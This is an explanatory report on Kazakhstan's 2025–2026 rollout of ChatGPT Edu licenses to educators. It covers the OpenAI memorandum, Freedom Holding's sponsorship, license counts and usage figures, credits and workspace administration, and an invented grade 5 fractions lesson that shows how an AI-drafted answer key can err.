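# Kazakhstan's national rollout of ChatGPT Edu: licenses, teacher training and AI in the school curriculum

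## The program in outline and the school system behind it

ChatGPT Edu is the version of ChatGPT that the American company OpenAI sells to schools, colleges and universities. The institution manages its users' accounts, and the product has more privacy controls than the public version. In 2026 Kazakhstan, a Central Asian country of about 20 million people, began giving educators free licenses. Each license gives one named person an account for a year. Freedom Holding, a Nasdaq-listed financial group, pays for the licenses, and Bilim Group, a Kazakh education-technology company, integrates the product locally.

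Alongside the licenses, the government is training teachers and revising the school curriculum. In March 2026, the plan was to connect 200,000 staff of kindergartens, schools and vocational colleges to ChatGPT Edu by the end of the year, according to El.kz's *ChatGPT Edu in Kazakhstan* (2026). El.kz's *How AI to be integrated into Kazakhstan’s schools* reports that over 350,000 teachers have completed the training. *Школьников в Казахстане будут обучать работать с искусственным интеллектом* (Басенова, 2026) describes how the Ministry of Education added "and Artificial Intelligence" to the names of two subjects, Digital Literacy in grades 1–4 and Informatics in grades 5–11, and wrote 43 new learning goals for them.

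The ChatGPT Edu licenses, the teacher training and the AI curriculum are separate undertakings, though news reports often treat them as one. A teacher may finish the training and have no license, and a pupil may study neural networks in grade 10 without ever logging in to ChatGPT Edu.

### Who gets an account

The official allocation contains no licenses for school pupils. The government's announcement of its memorandum with OpenAI, gov.kz's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*, lists the recipients as "educators and staff". In January 2026, The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative* gave a breakdown of all 165,000 licenses: 100,000 for educators in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 for university teachers and administrators, and 2,200 for participants in Astana Hub, a technology park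 for start-ups.

Kazakhstan's focus on teachers fits OpenAI's usual approach. When it launched Education for Countries, its program of agreements with governments and university bodies, OpenAI (2026) explained that national rollouts start with educators and include high-school pupils later through small pilots. University students already use ChatGPT Edu in many places. Valerie Focke, who leads the company's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described teachers as the primary users in Kazakhstan in an interview for The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*. Estonia, which joined the program at the same time, has more student users than teacher users. OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu was reaching over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers there by May 2026.

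In June 2026 the Ministry of Science and Higher Education listed students and researchers among the recipients of the 165,000 licenses, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). The Russian word it used, *студенты*, means people at a university or college, so the statement does not indicate that schoolchildren received accounts. But it does not match the January breakdown, which set aside no licenses for students. In November, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev mentioned only university teachers, as Гринько (2026) reported in *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI*. Some university students may hold accounts, but the public figures do not show whether they do.

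Schoolchildren therefore encounter ChatGPT Edu mostly through worksheets or tests that teachers have drafted with it. The state is building a separate product for pupils, the National AI Education Platform, which is meant to set each child personalized tasks and alert the teacher when a pupil falls behind. Its trial began in ten rural schools on September 1, 2026, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстанда ауыл мектептеріне арналған ұлттық ЖИ-білім беру платформасының пилоттық жобасы іске қосылды* (2026).

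### How a generative model writes, and why it can be wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. The text in ChatGPT comes from a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, gradually adjusting those numbers so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. Further training then rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks judge to be good. When a teacher types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

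That basic loop has no step for checking facts. The model learns grammar and a confident tone from patterns found throughout its training text, but the founding date of a particular village school may appear there once or never. The model can still produce a plausible date. A teacher who asks for a reading list on local history may get a correctly formatted reference to a book that does not exist. Specialists call such errors hallucinations. Developers reduce them by connecting the model to web search and training it to indicate uncertainty, and newer models make fewer of them. But false sentences still read as smoothly as true ones, so someone who knows the subject has to check the output. The Ministry of Education's rules for ChatGPT Edu reflect this in at least one respect. The tool may draft assessment criteria and give a first analysis of a pupil's work, but the teacher still issues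 the final grade, as El.kz reported.

### Pupils, schools and teachers

General schooling in Kazakhstan runs from grade 1 to grade 11. A "college" is a vocational school that students enter after grade 9 or 11, not a university. On September 1, 2026, a record 4.1 million children started the school year, over 380,000 of them in first grade, according to Время's *57 новых школ открылись 1 сентября* (2026). That is about a fifth of the population. They attend 8,048 general schools, up from 7,920 two years earlier, according to Казахстанская правда's *Свыше 380 тысяч первоклассников впервые сядут за школьные парты* (2026).

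In August 2025 the government expected 4.1 million pupils for the 2025–26 school year, according to primeminister.kz (2025). The Bureau of National Statistics and the Ministry of Education later put the total at 3.9 million, according to Tengrinews.kz's *Record number of schoolchildren recorded in Kazakhstan*. The larger number was a forecast made before the start of term, which may fully explain the difference.

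Suleimenova, the education minister, told the annual teachers' conference in August 2026 that 65% of schools are rural and that over 1.5 million children attend them (Азнабакиева, 2026, *В этом году в Казахстане построят еще 49 сельских школ*). Given the national totals, this means most pupils attend urban schools, which average about 900 pupils, while rural schools average somewhat under 300. Many rural schools are far smaller and are officially called small-staffed schools. They have few pupils in each grade, and one teacher often takes several grades in the same room.

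Remote schools also used to have poor internet connections. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*, which uses data from 2020 to 2022, puts internet coverage at 78% of the country during the pandemic, when over 7,000 schools taught online. Some villages without access received lessons by television and radio. Connectivity was still a concern in 2026, when officials inspected schools' internet connections as well as their computers in choosing sites for the AI pilots. The government hopes that AI will narrow the gap in opportunity between towns and villages, but that depends on equipment that villages have tended to get last.

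Overcrowding is the other long-standing problem. Many Kazakh schools teach one group of children in the morning and another in the afternoon, and some need a third shift. In November 2026 deputy education minister Zhaiyk Sharabasov counted 36 three-shift schools, 23 of them in Almaty region and eight in West Kazakhstan region, along with 27 school buildings in unsafe condition and a nationwide shortage of 200,000 places. Тастанова (2026), in *Школьная арифметика*, also reported that 1,342 new schools had been built in seven years, with room for more than a million pupils. Both the number of three-shift schools and the shortage of places have fallen to about a quarter of what they were five years ago, according to Караван's *За последние пять лет в Казахстане построено 1120 школ* (2026). The building program continues alongside the ChatGPT Edu rollout.

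Schools teach mainly in Kazakh or Russian. A worksheet written in one language is of little use in classes taught in the other until somebody translates it, and the same teacher often works in both. This is a large part of why a tool that can handle materials in Kazakh, Russian and English is attractive. Its use in Kazakh calls for caution, though, because language models are trained on far less Kazakh text than Russian or English.

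The number of teachers is harder to establish. If the training figure counts each person once, there are at least 350,000. The same round number appeared several years ago in the U.S. Commerce Department's guide, which reported that over 350,000 teachers were receiving training in IT and "cyber-pedagogy". That was probably close to the whole teaching force at the time. If there are at least 350,000 schoolteachers, 200,000 licenses would cover at most 57% of them, and fewer in practice because kindergarten and college staff use the same licenses.

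### Which ministry runs what

Responsibility is split between three ministries. The Ministry of Education, under Zhuldyz Suleimenova, oversees kindergartens, schools and vocational colleges, so it is responsible for teacher training, the curriculum and most license holders. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education, under Sayasat Nurbek, oversees universities and research. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development handles national AI policy. Its head, Zhaslan Madiyev, is also a deputy prime minister. He met a visiting OpenAI delegation in June 2026 to discuss the deployment of ChatGPT Edu, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries*.

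The Ministry of Education did not sign the memorandum with OpenAI, although its institutions receive the largest share of the licenses. The AI ministry and the science ministry signed for the government, and Freedom Holding and the telecommunications company Kazakhtelecom also signed. This division of responsibility between ministries explains some of the confusion in the published numbers. The Ministry of Education's figure of 200,000 licenses covers only its own kindergartens, schools and colleges, while the science ministry's figure of 165,000 includes universities.

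The system is highly centralized, but the country's 20 regional and big-city administrations, the akimats, also play a part. They helped select the pilot schools, and suppliers ask them to pay for services. In the autumn of 2026, Kazakhtelecom wrote to all 20, offering to connect their schools and colleges to the National Educational Platform, the state system for gradebooks and pupil records. *Дети по тарифу* (Киселёв, 2026) reports that the price was 375,000 tenge (roughly $840) a month for each institution, before tax. Schools pay nothing for ChatGPT Edu, but the digital system around it may cost more.

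### The place of the program in national policy

Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. By then Kazakhstan had set up the AI ministry and, in November 2025, adopted a law on AI. It has since added a Digital Code, and Kazakh researchers have developed the main components of two national language models, KazLLM and AlemLLM. Schools are one part of a much broader training effort. By September 2026, some 55,000 civil servants had taken a state course in using AI at work, and 2,376 teenagers were studying at TUMO Astana, a free center for 12- to 18-year-olds, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-ді дамыту жағдайында кадр даярлау жүйесінің жаңа моделі қалыптасуда* (2026). The new Qazaq AI Research University had 525 students that month. It had planned for 600 students and trainees, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Education*.

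The central document for secondary schools is the decree that President Tokayev signed on May 12, 2026, which Kemelova (2026) covers in *Kazakhstan Adopts Decree to Introduce AI into Secondary Education System*. By late August he was complaining in a public speech that the government had not properly carried it out. In the same speech he explained the hurry by describing AI tools as "not amusing toys, but a means of earning a living" (translated by Pokidaev, 2026, in *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan’s School AI Rollout*).

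That argument is about pupils' future jobs, and it supports the new curriculum much better than it supports the licenses. The Ministry of Education defends the licenses by saying they should relieve teachers of paperwork and speed up lesson preparation. *Между книгой и ИИ* (Гани, 2026) reports that Tokayev made a similar argument on Teachers' Day in October, saying that technology should free time for mentoring and live work with children. The two aims need different evidence, because the hours teachers save are a poor measure of what pupils can do with AI, and a good result in the renamed computing course would not show that ChatGPT Edu had helped anyone.

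### Timeline, September 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Work begins on the phased revision of school programs to include AI | Басенова |
| November 6, 2025 | Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign a memorandum during Tokayev's visit to the United States | The Astana Times |
| November 2025 | Kazakhstan adopts its law on AI | Басенова |
| January 21, 2026 | OpenAI launches Education for Countries, with Kazakhstan in the first group | OpenAI |
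| March 11, 2026 | News appears of the plan to connect 200,000 educators during the year | El.kz |
| May 12, 2026 | Tokayev signs the decree on AI in secondary education | Kemelova |
| May 20, 2026 | OpenAI reports that the deployment spans all 20 regions | OpenAI |
| June 2–5, 2026 | An OpenAI delegation visits Astana and Almaty | Forbes.kz |
| Late August 2026 | Tokayev criticizes the government for delays in carrying out the decree | Pokidaev |
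| September 1, 2026 | The AI pilot starts in ten small-staffed rural schools | Astana TV |
| September 2026 | The Ministry of Education approves a standard for the use of AI | Гани |
| November 4, 2026 | The press reveals Kazakhtelecom's price for the National Educational Platform | Киселёв |
| November 19, 2026 | Tokayev announces that university teachers have access to ChatGPT Edu | Гринько |

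## The agreement with OpenAI and the count of licenses

The licenses depend on a memorandum of understanding and a separate commercial contract. Five parties signed the memorandum in Washington on November 6, 2025: the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, Kazakhtelecom, Freedom Holding and OpenAI. It provides for at least 165,000 licenses a year for three years, according to gov.kz. In January 2026 the technology park Astana Hub reported that OpenAI, Freedom Holding and Bilim Group had signed the contract, which it called the main agreement. The ministries coordinate the program but are not parties to the contract.

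A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do, and a court may not be able to enforce it. Freedom Holding signed another one in November 2025, with the AI ministry and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Annual Report 2026* (2026) calls it non-binding. The public announcements do not make clear whether the OpenAI memorandum is legally binding. They also omit the contract's price, length and termination conditions.

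Freedom Holding's press release of November 7, *OpenAI and Freedom Holding Corp. to Advance Digital Education In Kazakhstan* (PR Newswire, 2025), instead refers to a "strategic agreement" between the government, OpenAI and Freedom, and omits Kazakhtelecom and the three-year term. Cyprus Mail repeated the three-party version in its February 2026 coverage of the company's quarterly results. The date, city and number of licenses match the government's account, so both versions probably refer to the same occasion, though the parties may have signed more than one document that day.

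### What each party gives and gets

Freedom Holding pays for the licenses, but it is less clear what it gets in return. The annual report defines sponsorship in general terms, as support that a company exchanges for "brand visibility" and association with the activity. The group's bank in Kazakhstan doubled its customers to about five million in a year. One of its products is a prepaid card for children aged 5 to 18, which connects to educational platforms and pays cashback for good grades. The annual report does not link the card to ChatGPT Edu, but a company that sells such a product has commercial reasons to want a good reputation in schools.

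OpenAI provides the software and support in Kazakh and Russian, and agreed to send specialists to joint training sessions for users, starting in January 2026. In exchange, it gets a sponsor who pays for 165,000 accounts, a national example to show other governments, and access to teachers in a country where its consumer product is already popular. During its June visit, OpenAI told the AI ministry that Kazakhstan was among the top 30 countries for consumer ChatGPT use per person, ahead of Kyrgyzstan (52nd) and Uzbekistan (58th), according to gov.kz. The ranking covers only ChatGPT, though the ministry's headline presented it as a high level of "AI adoption".

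Bilim Group connects ChatGPT Edu to the systems schools use. Educators activate their licenses on a page of its BilimClass platform, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools*, and the company also helps write the guidance on using AI in teaching. Bilim Group runs more than 15 digital education products, as The Astana Times noted, and its training arm, Bilim UpSkill, organized OpenAI's June visit. The announcements do not mention a fee for its work.

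The government coordinates the rollout across ministries and institutions and integrates ChatGPT Edu into national education standards and teachers' professional development. In return, it receives the licenses at no cost to the state budget. Astana Hub described the funding as entirely private, with no external grants. This funding covers only the licenses. Schools still need computers and internet access, and someone has to pay for teachers' training hours. Kazakhtelecom signed the memorandum, but neither the government's announcement nor Freedom's describes its role.

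The Ministry of Education did not sign the memorandum, but Timur Turlov, the founder and chief executive of Freedom Holding, said in February 2026 that the company had since agreed the distribution of licenses with that ministry and the ministries of science and digital development. His remarks appear in *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan* (2026), a college website's repost of an article from the Kazakh outlet Digital Business.

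### The unpublished price

None of the announcements gives a price. Freedom Holding files detailed accounts with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because it trades on Nasdaq. The long list of social projects in its annual report for the year to March 31, 2026 includes items as small as ten scholarships at a university in Karaganda, but not ChatGPT Edu. The report's notes on related parties and financial commitments contain no figure for OpenAI either.

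The cost of the licenses may be part of a larger total. Freedom Holding Corp. spent $103.3 million on advertising and sponsorship during the year and $222.3 million on general and administrative expenses, which include software support and charity. It also put $61.1 million through its charitable foundation, Freedom Shapagat, according to its summary of its annual results. These totals are too broad to show what the licenses cost. On March 11, 2026, El.kz described the official launch in schools as still to come, so most of the first year's expense may fall in the accounts for the year to March 2027.

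For 165,000 users, each dollar of the monthly price per license adds $1.98 million to the annual bill. At $10 a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the licenses would cost about $20 million a year. Freedom spent a similar amount, $20.7 million, on sponsoring Kazakhstan's chess federation and a youth football league in fiscal 2026. It could plausibly pay that much each year for three years, but the real price could be well above or below $10.

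Reports about Freedom's AI agreements also mention $2 billion. This is a preliminary internal estimate for a large data center in Kazakhstan, the subject of the NVIDIA memorandum, and Freedom intends to seek much of the money from outside investors. Turlov discussed the data center and the ChatGPT Edu project together in February, so they are easy to confuse.

### Why some reports give 165,000 and others 200,000

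The 165,000 licenses are the national total for the first year. The Ministry of Education's institutions get 100,000, and universities and Astana Hub share the rest. Some of Astana Hub's licenses may go to learners. Its managing director, Valeriya Tyo, said that access would help students at Tomorrow School, where students learn from one another, and in the Tech Orda training program.

The Ministry of Education's figure of 200,000 licenses combines two batches. In March 2026, El.kz reported that the ministry had distributed the first 100,000, the largest share to schools, and planned another 100,000 for the second half of the year.

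The second batch cannot come from the original 165,000 licenses, because the other 65,000 already have recipients. If all the planned licenses were in use at once, the national total would be 265,000. That would be consistent with the memorandum, which provides for "at least" 165,000 a year. The ministry may instead have been counting on licenses from the memorandum's second year, which would begin in November 2026 if the term runs from the signing. El.kz's report does not identify the source of the additional licenses or who would pay for them.

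There is no public sign that anyone has funded or delivered the second batch of 100,000 licenses, so it is best treated as a plan for now. In February, Turlov referred to 165,000 licenses that had financing. Two ministries gave the same total in June but differed on whether access had already been provided. The AI ministry wrote that 165,000 educators "are being granted access", while Forbes.kz reported the Ministry of Science and Higher Education as saying that institutions and users had already received 165,000 licenses. Both statements predate the second half of the year, so they do not rule out a later delivery.

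Ак Жайык's *От ChatGPT до новых школ* gives the only regional figure available: about 5,000 educators in the Atyrau region had received licenses by mid-August 2026. This figure cannot show whether the second batch had begun to arrive. It matches an equal share of the first 100,000 licenses among Kazakhstan's 20 regions and big cities, but these differ greatly in population, and the figure may include university staff.

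The three-year promise amounts to 495,000 annual licenses, but the announcements do not specify whether the same 165,000 people would keep their accounts for all three years or new people would receive the licenses each year. Giving them to new people would reach more educators, but earlier users would lose their accounts unless somebody paid to renew them. DKNews.kz reported that Freedom had secured 165,000 annual licenses, enough for one year. Licenses for the second and third years depend on the memorandum.

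### How many teachers have a license, and how many use it

There are too few licenses to give every teacher an account, although promotional statements suggest otherwise. Turlov said in February that "each teacher will receive a smart assistant". The first 100,000 licenses would cover at most 29% of the 350,000 teachers whom the government reports as trained, and the full 200,000 would cover at most 57%.

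Universities seem better supplied than schools. Their 62,800 licenses are for administrators as well as teachers, and Tokayev said in November, according to Гринько, that the country's university teachers had received access, though he gave no number. Officials have made no comparable statement about schoolteachers. The minister for AI, Madiyev, promised in January that the program would follow "the principle of equal access", but the announcements do not cover how schools choose which teachers receive a license.

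Holders must also activate their licenses before they can use them. OpenAI's May 2026 update is the most informative source on actual use. In the first month, OpenAI counted 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan, who sent 1.5 million prompts (the questions and instructions that users type). The number of active educators equals 27% of the 165,000 licenses. If they all worked in kindergartens, schools and colleges, it would equal 44% of the first batch of licenses for those institutions.

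The average was 34 prompts per active user, or between one and two per working day. This could reflect a useful habit or a few evenings of experimenting, and a small group of enthusiasts may have sent most of the messages. OpenAI did not specify which month it counted or how much a person had to do to be "active". It also did not publish how many accounts educators had activated by then, which makes the 27% hard to interpret. If many people were still waiting for access, the rate of use among those who had it was higher. But interest in a new tool often falls after the first few weeks. A count from the autumn term would be much more informative.

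| Number | What it counts | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 | Annual licenses for the whole country | Ministries differ on whether delivery was complete in June 2026 | gov.kz, Forbes.kz |
| 100,000 | The part for kindergartens, schools and colleges | Distributed by March 2026 | El.kz |
| 62,800 | The part for university teachers and administrators | Tokayev reported access in November 2026, without a number | Astana Hub, Гринько |
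| 2,200 | The part for Astana Hub participants | Delivery not reported separately | Astana Hub |
| 200,000 | The first 100,000 plus a second 100,000 for the Ministry of Education | Second half planned, with no public confirmation of funding or delivery | El.kz |
| 44,000 | Active educators in the first month | Reported May 20, 2026 | OpenAI |

### Education for Countries

Kazakhstan made its deal 11 weeks before OpenAI announced Education for Countries on January 21, 2026. The deal then became part of this international program. OpenAI offered participating governments and university bodies access to its tools, joint research on learning, training with certificates, and contact with the other members. The launch announcement contains no standard price, length of commitment or minimum number of users.

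The members have done quite different things. Estonia provides ChatGPT Edu to secondary school pupils. Jordan has an AI education assistant, Siraj, which over a million students have tried. OpenAI's example for Greece in May was a program for AI start-ups, which chose 21 companies from 240 applicants. Membership is therefore weak evidence of what a country has bought, and Kazakhstan's terms have to come from its own agreements.

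Sources differ on which members joined first. OpenAI's first group had eight members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors. Turlov said in February that Kazakhstan had joined the first wave with Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and three other countries. OpenAI's list is the better authority. The company welcomed Singapore to the program only on May 20, four months after the launch.

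OpenAI wrote in May that deployments in the program "begin as research partnerships" and use its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for studying how AI affects learners. OpenAI's Valerie Focke also promised Kazakhstan an assessment of impact. Yet OpenAI's account of results in Kazakhstan included only training totals, an opinion survey and the usage figures. OpenAI named the University of Tartu and Stanford as research partners for Estonia and gave the size of the study, but it named no research partner for Kazakhstan and announced no study design or publication date.

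Kazakhstan's evaluation would be more convincing with an independent partner, since OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result and owns the measuring tools. If the Ministry of Education chose by lot which schools received the planned second batch of licenses first, researchers could compare those schools with the ones still waiting. El.kz called the rollout in schools a pilot, while DKNews.kz said the project was not one. The ministry planned to double the school rollout within the year, and El.kz's report mentioned no evaluation before the expansion.

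### Dependence on one supplier

OpenAI supplies the model, Freedom Holding funds the program, and users access it through Bilim Group. The program has no announced substitute for any of the three companies. OpenAI could raise its prices or change the product, and Freedom could spend its sponsorship budget on something else.

An SEC penalty or a long dispute with the agency could make a voluntary expense harder for Freedom to justify to shareholders. On March 11, 2026, the company and Turlov received a Wells Notice, a letter warning that the SEC's staff intends to recommend a civil enforcement action. The investigation concerns matters such as trade settlement and relationships with certain large trading clients, not schools. A Wells Notice is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and both recipients are contesting the staff's preliminary view. Freedom was also profitable in fiscal 2026,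 with net income of $153.3 million.

If the accounts closed, teachers could still use lesson plans and tests they had saved as ordinary documents. Most of what they have learned about writing instructions and checking answers would also remain useful, because competing chatbots work in much the same way. Custom GPTs are assistants that a teacher sets up inside ChatGPT with standing instructions and reference files, and the teacher would have to rebuild them in another product. Switching will therefore become harder if schools begin to organize shared work around them.

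Kazakh schools also use other AI products. The Almaty education department counted over 200,000 teachers, pupils and other participants in the city's education system who were using AI platforms such as Google's Gemini and NotebookLM and the design tool Canva (Тихонова, *Не подсказка, а инструмент*, 2026). A domestic product, WONK, offers an AI tutor and automatic timetables. In June 2026, 33 institutions and about 20,000 people were using it (Kazinform, *Казахстанские школы тестируют ИИ на практике*, 2026). Teachers who lost ChatGPT Edu would have alternatives, although replacing national access with accounts that an institution can manage would take time and money.

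Officials have not responded directly to the concern about dependence, but they have given parts of a reply in speeches. Sayasat Nurbek, the science minister, said in January, "We are not training users of artificial intelligence—we are training its creators". Tokayev argued in November that technological self-sufficiency depends above all on progress in education and science, and he mentioned the national language models in the same speech as the OpenAI partnership. On this view, American software can help teachers now while Kazakhstan develops its own capacity. The argument would be stronger if the government had said whether, or when, a Kazakh model might replace ChatGPT Edu in teachers' work.

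OpenAI's Focke told The Astana Times that small experiments would not produce the change Kazakhstan wants, and that success depends on the systems around the technology, including teacher training and suitable curricula. That is a reasonable case for investing in people, whose skills would outlast a contract, but it does not require a single supplier. In its own May update, OpenAI describes Singapore's education ministry as trying AI tools from several partners.

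The announcements contain no plan for a fourth year. The promised term ends in November 2028 if it runs from the signing, or in early 2029 if it runs from the first use of the licenses. Freedom could then extend its sponsorship, or the state could begin to pay. At the illustrative price of $10 a month per account, keeping 165,000 accounts would cost the budget about $20 million a year, and 265,000 would cost almost $32 million. By then thousands of teachers would have built their routines around the product, which would weaken the government's negotiating position. Kazakhstan has recently faced another late charge. Kazakhtelecom obtained pupils' data without a tender, as Киселёв reported, and then asked the regional and big-city governments to pay a monthly fee for each school and college connected to its platform. The ministries would still have a choice if they agreed on a renewal price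 now or tested a second supplier in some regions before 2028.

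## What ChatGPT Edu gives a teacher and how well it handles Kazakh

A teacher who activates a license gets the usual ChatGPT interface inside a workspace, a closed area that an institution administers for its own users. The teacher can ask questions, upload documents, search the web and have ChatGPT analyze a spreadsheet. Anyone can do most of this with a free account. How much more the license offers depends on the workspace's settings and on whether the contract includes credits, the units in which OpenAI charges institutions for advanced features. The announcements of Kazakhstan's program mention neither the settings nor credits.

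### Models and credits

ChatGPT lets users choose how long the model works on a question. It answers immediately at the Instant level. At Medium, High and Extra High, it first generates intermediate reasoning, which takes longer but tends to help with multi-step problems. The Pro level is for the hardest tasks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes GPT-6 as available in ordinary chat for Enterprise, the corporate version, but does not clearly state whether Edu workspaces have it too. Edu users can get the newer GPT-6.2 models as a preview in Work and Codex, the parts of the product for longer tasks and programming, but only after the workspace's owner enables them. GPT-6 Astra, which powers the Pro level, is also off until the owner enables it. The government promised educators access to "OpenAI's latest models" when it signed the memorandum, but whether a given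 teacher has them depends partly on an administrator.

According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, an Edu institution buys a pool of credits in its contract for all its users to share. Web search, file upload and canvas (an editing window for drafts) need no credits. Instant messages are also unlimited, within safeguards against abuse. On OpenAI's price list of early November 2026, a message to GPT-6 costs 10 credits at Medium or above and 50 at the Pro level. Each user can also create three images and run five deep research queries in any 24 hours without using credits. In deep research, ChatGPT searches many web pages and writes a report with references.

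An Edu license is much more limited without credits. The University of Illinois, in *generative AI, ChatGPT EDU, Licensing*, tells its staff that they must buy credits to use thinking models or Codex. If Kazakhstan's licenses came on the same terms with no credits, teachers would have unlimited quick answers but would lack the slower levels, which are better suited to working out an answer key. If educators in Kazakhstan had used those levels, at 10 credits per prompt, for every prompt they sent in the first month OpenAI counted, they would have used 15 million credits.

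The default settings could also lead to unexpected charges. Unless an owner sets a ceiling, use can continue after a workspace's credit pool runs out, and OpenAI may bill for it under the agreement. A ceiling of zero blocks new requests that need credits. Owners and administrators can also set a monthly limit for each person, which can vary by group, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Some institutions have older contracts with fixed limits instead of credits, and Kazakhstan may have negotiated its own terms.

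### What the license adds to free ChatGPT

In June 2026 OpenAI still listed "substantially higher message limits" among the advantages of Edu over the free version. That advantage has since shrunk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now says that free users get unlimited everyday text messages, with separate limits for uploads, data analysis and images, and may see advertisements in some countries. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and can tell it to think for longer.

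| Feature | Free ChatGPT | ChatGPT Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday text messages | Unlimited | Unlimited at the Instant level |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Luna | Depends on the workspace's settings |
| Longer reasoning | "Think" option, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Stronger models, for credits on credit-based contracts |
| File upload | Yes, with a limit | Yes, without using credits |
| Images | Yes, with a limit | Three per 24 hours, then for credits |
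| Custom GPTs | Use existing ones only | Create and share them, if the workspace allows it |
| Control of the account | The user | The institution |

A teacher who wants an occasional worksheet may therefore notice little difference. The license is more useful to teachers who work with long documents or share materials with colleagues, and to schools that want to manage staff accounts under stricter privacy terms.

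Since September 2026, Edu users have also had ChatGPT in a Microsoft Word sidebar, where they can revise a passage or fix formatting without copying text back and forth. This suits teachers, who keep many of their lesson plans as documents. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, this use is metered by the token, and the school's Microsoft 365 administrator must allow the add-in.

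### Custom GPTs and study mode

The government's announcement of the memorandum named custom GPTs as one of the product's advanced features. A mathematics teacher could set one up with standing instructions to write in Kazakh for grade 5, attach a glossary from the textbook, and share it with the department. Teachers would then not have to repeat the instructions in every chat.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and moving users to plugins, which combine instructions and reference files with connections to other applications. *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* says that most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new GPTs on October 26, 2026, and that standard retirement follows on December 11. OpenAI has not published a date for Edu workspaces, which should follow the notices it sends them. In early December it still listed GPT creation as available in Edu. Teachers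 who have built a custom GPT will probably have to move it before Kazakhstan's three-year agreement ends, even if the country stays with OpenAI. Keeping the instructions and files as ordinary documents would make the move easier.

Study mode is designed for learners: ChatGPT asks what they already know, gives hints and checks their understanding instead of going straight to the answer. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it is available on every plan, including the free one, so an individual user doesn't need an Edu license for it. A teacher might use it to work through an exercise as a pupil would. In some Edu workspaces, an administrator can make study mode compulsory for regular chats, but not for custom GPTs or Projects, which are folders for related chats and files. OpenAI warns that study mode can make mistakes and sometimes gives the answer outright.

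### How an account is created and run

According to OpenAI, someone must add a teacher to a workspace, and the teacher must then sign in to prove their identity. In a single school, an administrator can email the teacher an invitation. Large institutions usually automate both steps. Directory synchronization copies the staff list from the institution's records, and single sign-on lets staff use their existing work accounts.

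The announcements do not explain how Bilim Group's activation page connects to OpenAI's system, whether the country has one large workspace or many, or who owns them. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists four built-in roles. A member uses the features that the workspace permits, and an analytics viewer can also see usage statistics. An admin helps manage members and groups. The owner controls billing, membership, identity settings and the overall configuration. If a ministry or Bilim Group holds the owner role for everyone, a school cannot turn on a stronger model for its own teachers.

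Owners can also see how much people use the product. In October 2026 OpenAI added a per-user report to the statistics administrators can export, so Kazakhstan's administrators should be able to produce a usage count for the autumn term.

One OpenAI account can hold both a personal and a work workspace, according to OpenAI. But if the institution has registered its email domain and requires users to move out of their personal workspaces, teachers who already use ChatGPT have seven days to save their old conversations. They cannot enter the Edu workspace until they complete the move or close the personal one. When a teacher leaves and an administrator removes them from the workspace, their custom GPTs pass to a workspace owner.

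### One lesson, from the curriculum goal to the marks

The Ministry of Education expects teachers to use ChatGPT Edu to prepare lesson plans, tests and marking criteria, and to adapt materials for particular pupils. Orda.kz's *ChatGPT Among AI Tools Recommended for School Lessons in Kazakhstan* reports that the ministry has also issued recommendations with ready-made scenarios for using AI in lessons, covering ChatGPT, Canva, NotebookLM, Google Lens and other tools. The lesson below is an invented example of how such work might go.

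A grade 5 teacher in a Kazakh-language school is preparing a lesson on adding fractions with different denominators. The teacher pastes the learning goal from the official program into ChatGPT Edu and adds the length of the lesson and what the class did last week. The teacher then asks, in Kazakh, for a lesson plan, tasks at three levels of difficulty and a marking scheme.

If a teacher gives only the topic, the model may produce a convincing goal that belongs to another grade or another country's curriculum, and the plan built on it would look normal. Pasting the goal prevents this error.

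Suppose the draft contains these tasks:

| Level | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 + 1/5 | 13/15 |
| 3 | A girl reads 1/4 of a book on Monday and 1/6 on Tuesday. What part of the book is left? | 7/12 |

The levels make sense because the pupil converts one fraction in the first task, converts both in the second, and must also subtract the sum from the whole in the third. But the answer key might give 5/12 for the third task, which is the part the girl has already read rather than the part she has left. The working would be correct up to the last line, so a teacher who skims it could easily miss the mistake. It is safer to solve each task before looking at the key. The teacher should check again after any change, since ChatGPT may swap in easier numbers but leave the old answers in the marking scheme.

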